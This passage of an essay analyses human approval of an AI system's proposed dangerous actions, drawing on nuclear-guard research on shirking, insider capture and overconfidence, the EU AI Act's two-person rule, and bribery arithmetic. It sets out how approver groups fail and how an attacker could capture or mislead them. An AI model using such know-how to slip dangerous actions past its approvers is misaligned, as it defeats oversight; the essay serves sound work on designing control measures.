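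Sagan calls the second problem social shirking. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. According to The American Scholar's *On the Brink*, nobody double-checked the missiles because everyone assumed someone else would.

The harm from shirking depends on how quickly attention falls. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replied to Sagan by changing the assumptions in Sagan's example. In that example, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn also tried lowering it by 15 per cent, or by 5 per cent, of its current level. The same arithmetic applies to approvers when any one of them can stop a bad contract.

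| Approvers | Each loses 15 points per colleague | Each loses 15% per colleague | Each loses 5% per colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A sixth approver makes the whole group useless under Sagan's assumption, but a group of six is much better than one person under either of the other two assumptions. Bunn thinks such a complete failure is implausible, since many sites employ large guard forces, but he stresses that no public data show the true pattern. He proposed collecting data from mock attacks, and a company could collect its own by planting errors in the actions it gives to groups of different sizes to review.

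If approvers are as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's study, shirking would have to be severe to outweigh the benefit of adding more approvers. A lone tester caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. Five approvers working independently would together catch less than that only if each caught fewer than 3 per cent, a drop of almost four fifths. But if they all missed the same commands, the extra approvers would add nothing.

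Bunn also points out that a larger force can make better rules possible. With twenty guards instead of two, a site can have guards watching each other at every door, and Russian nuclear weapons guards work under a three-person rule. But a site that hires quickly may vet recruits less carefully. Suppose a company has three well-vetted approvers, each with a 5 per cent chance of capture, and two of them must consent. If it adds two hastily chosen people with a 30 per cent chance each and requires three consents out of five, an attacker's chance of success more than doubles, from 0.7 to 1.6 per cent.

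The harm from overconfidence, Sagan's third problem, depends on how managers respond to the added protection. With the 5 per cent chance of a common cause, moving from one approver to a three-of-five rule cuts the chance of a captured approval from 14.5 to 5.8 per cent. If managers then feel safe enough to let the AI system propose three times as many dangerous actions, they can expect more captured approvals than with one approver.

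*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation. Insider threats alone made extra guards backfire, and shirking made this worse. Overconfidence didn't cause a backfire by itself but left the system more exposed to insiders. Because the simulation uses Sagan's hypotheses, it shows that they could make extra guards backfire, not that they do at real sites.

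### The two-person requirement in European law

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that identifies people from camera footage. Before an organisation acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it, as Blue Note Logic's *Human oversight* sets out. The requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

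The rule is not yet in force because the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI in 2026. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act will apply to systems of this kind from 2 December 2027.

The words "separately verify" matter more than the number of reviewers. If each reviewer wrongly accepts 10 per cent of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept 1 per cent. If a blurred photograph would fool any reviewer in another 5 per cent of cases, both will accept about 6 per cent, and adding a third reviewer would lower that only to about 5 per cent. The paragraph doesn't require the two reviewers to use different evidence. It also gives each of them a veto, so a criminal could avoid arrest on a correct match by bribing one of them.

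### When enlargement helps and when it backfires

| | Raises the cost of capture | Lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Voting rule | More approvers must consent than before | The threshold stays the same |
| Bribes | Votes are secret, every yes is needed, or a rival pays for refusals | The attacker can see the votes and pay more for decisive ones |
| Reporting | Approvers readily report an approach | Each expects a colleague to report it |
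| Recruits | New approvers are at least as hard to capture | The company lowers its standards to fill the posts |
| Attention | Each approver checks the facts and records her own view | Each assumes that others have checked |
| Control | Each approver uses her own credentials and makes her own decision | One person or company can act for several |

A shared briefing doesn't belong in either column, because it sets a floor under the attacker's chance whatever the size of the group.

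Replacing the hospital company's two required signatures with a three-of-five rule would only slightly reduce the risk of a forced approval. If an attacker had a 10 per cent chance of capturing each approver independently, his chance of forcing an approval would fall from 1 to 0.9 per cent. His chance of blocking one would fall from 19 to 0.9 per cent, so the change would mainly protect the company against obstruction. But if he could see the votes and the approvers believed his promises, the bribes needed to get a bad contract approved in Dal Bó's example would fall from $202 to $5.

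If the company adds approvers, it should therefore keep their votes secret from suppliers. Alternatively, it could keep its two approvers and pay someone to check prices and delivery records without using the AI system. If these checks cut a briefing's chance of misleading both approvers from 5 to 1 per cent, the attacker's overall chance of success would fall from about 6 to 2 per cent.
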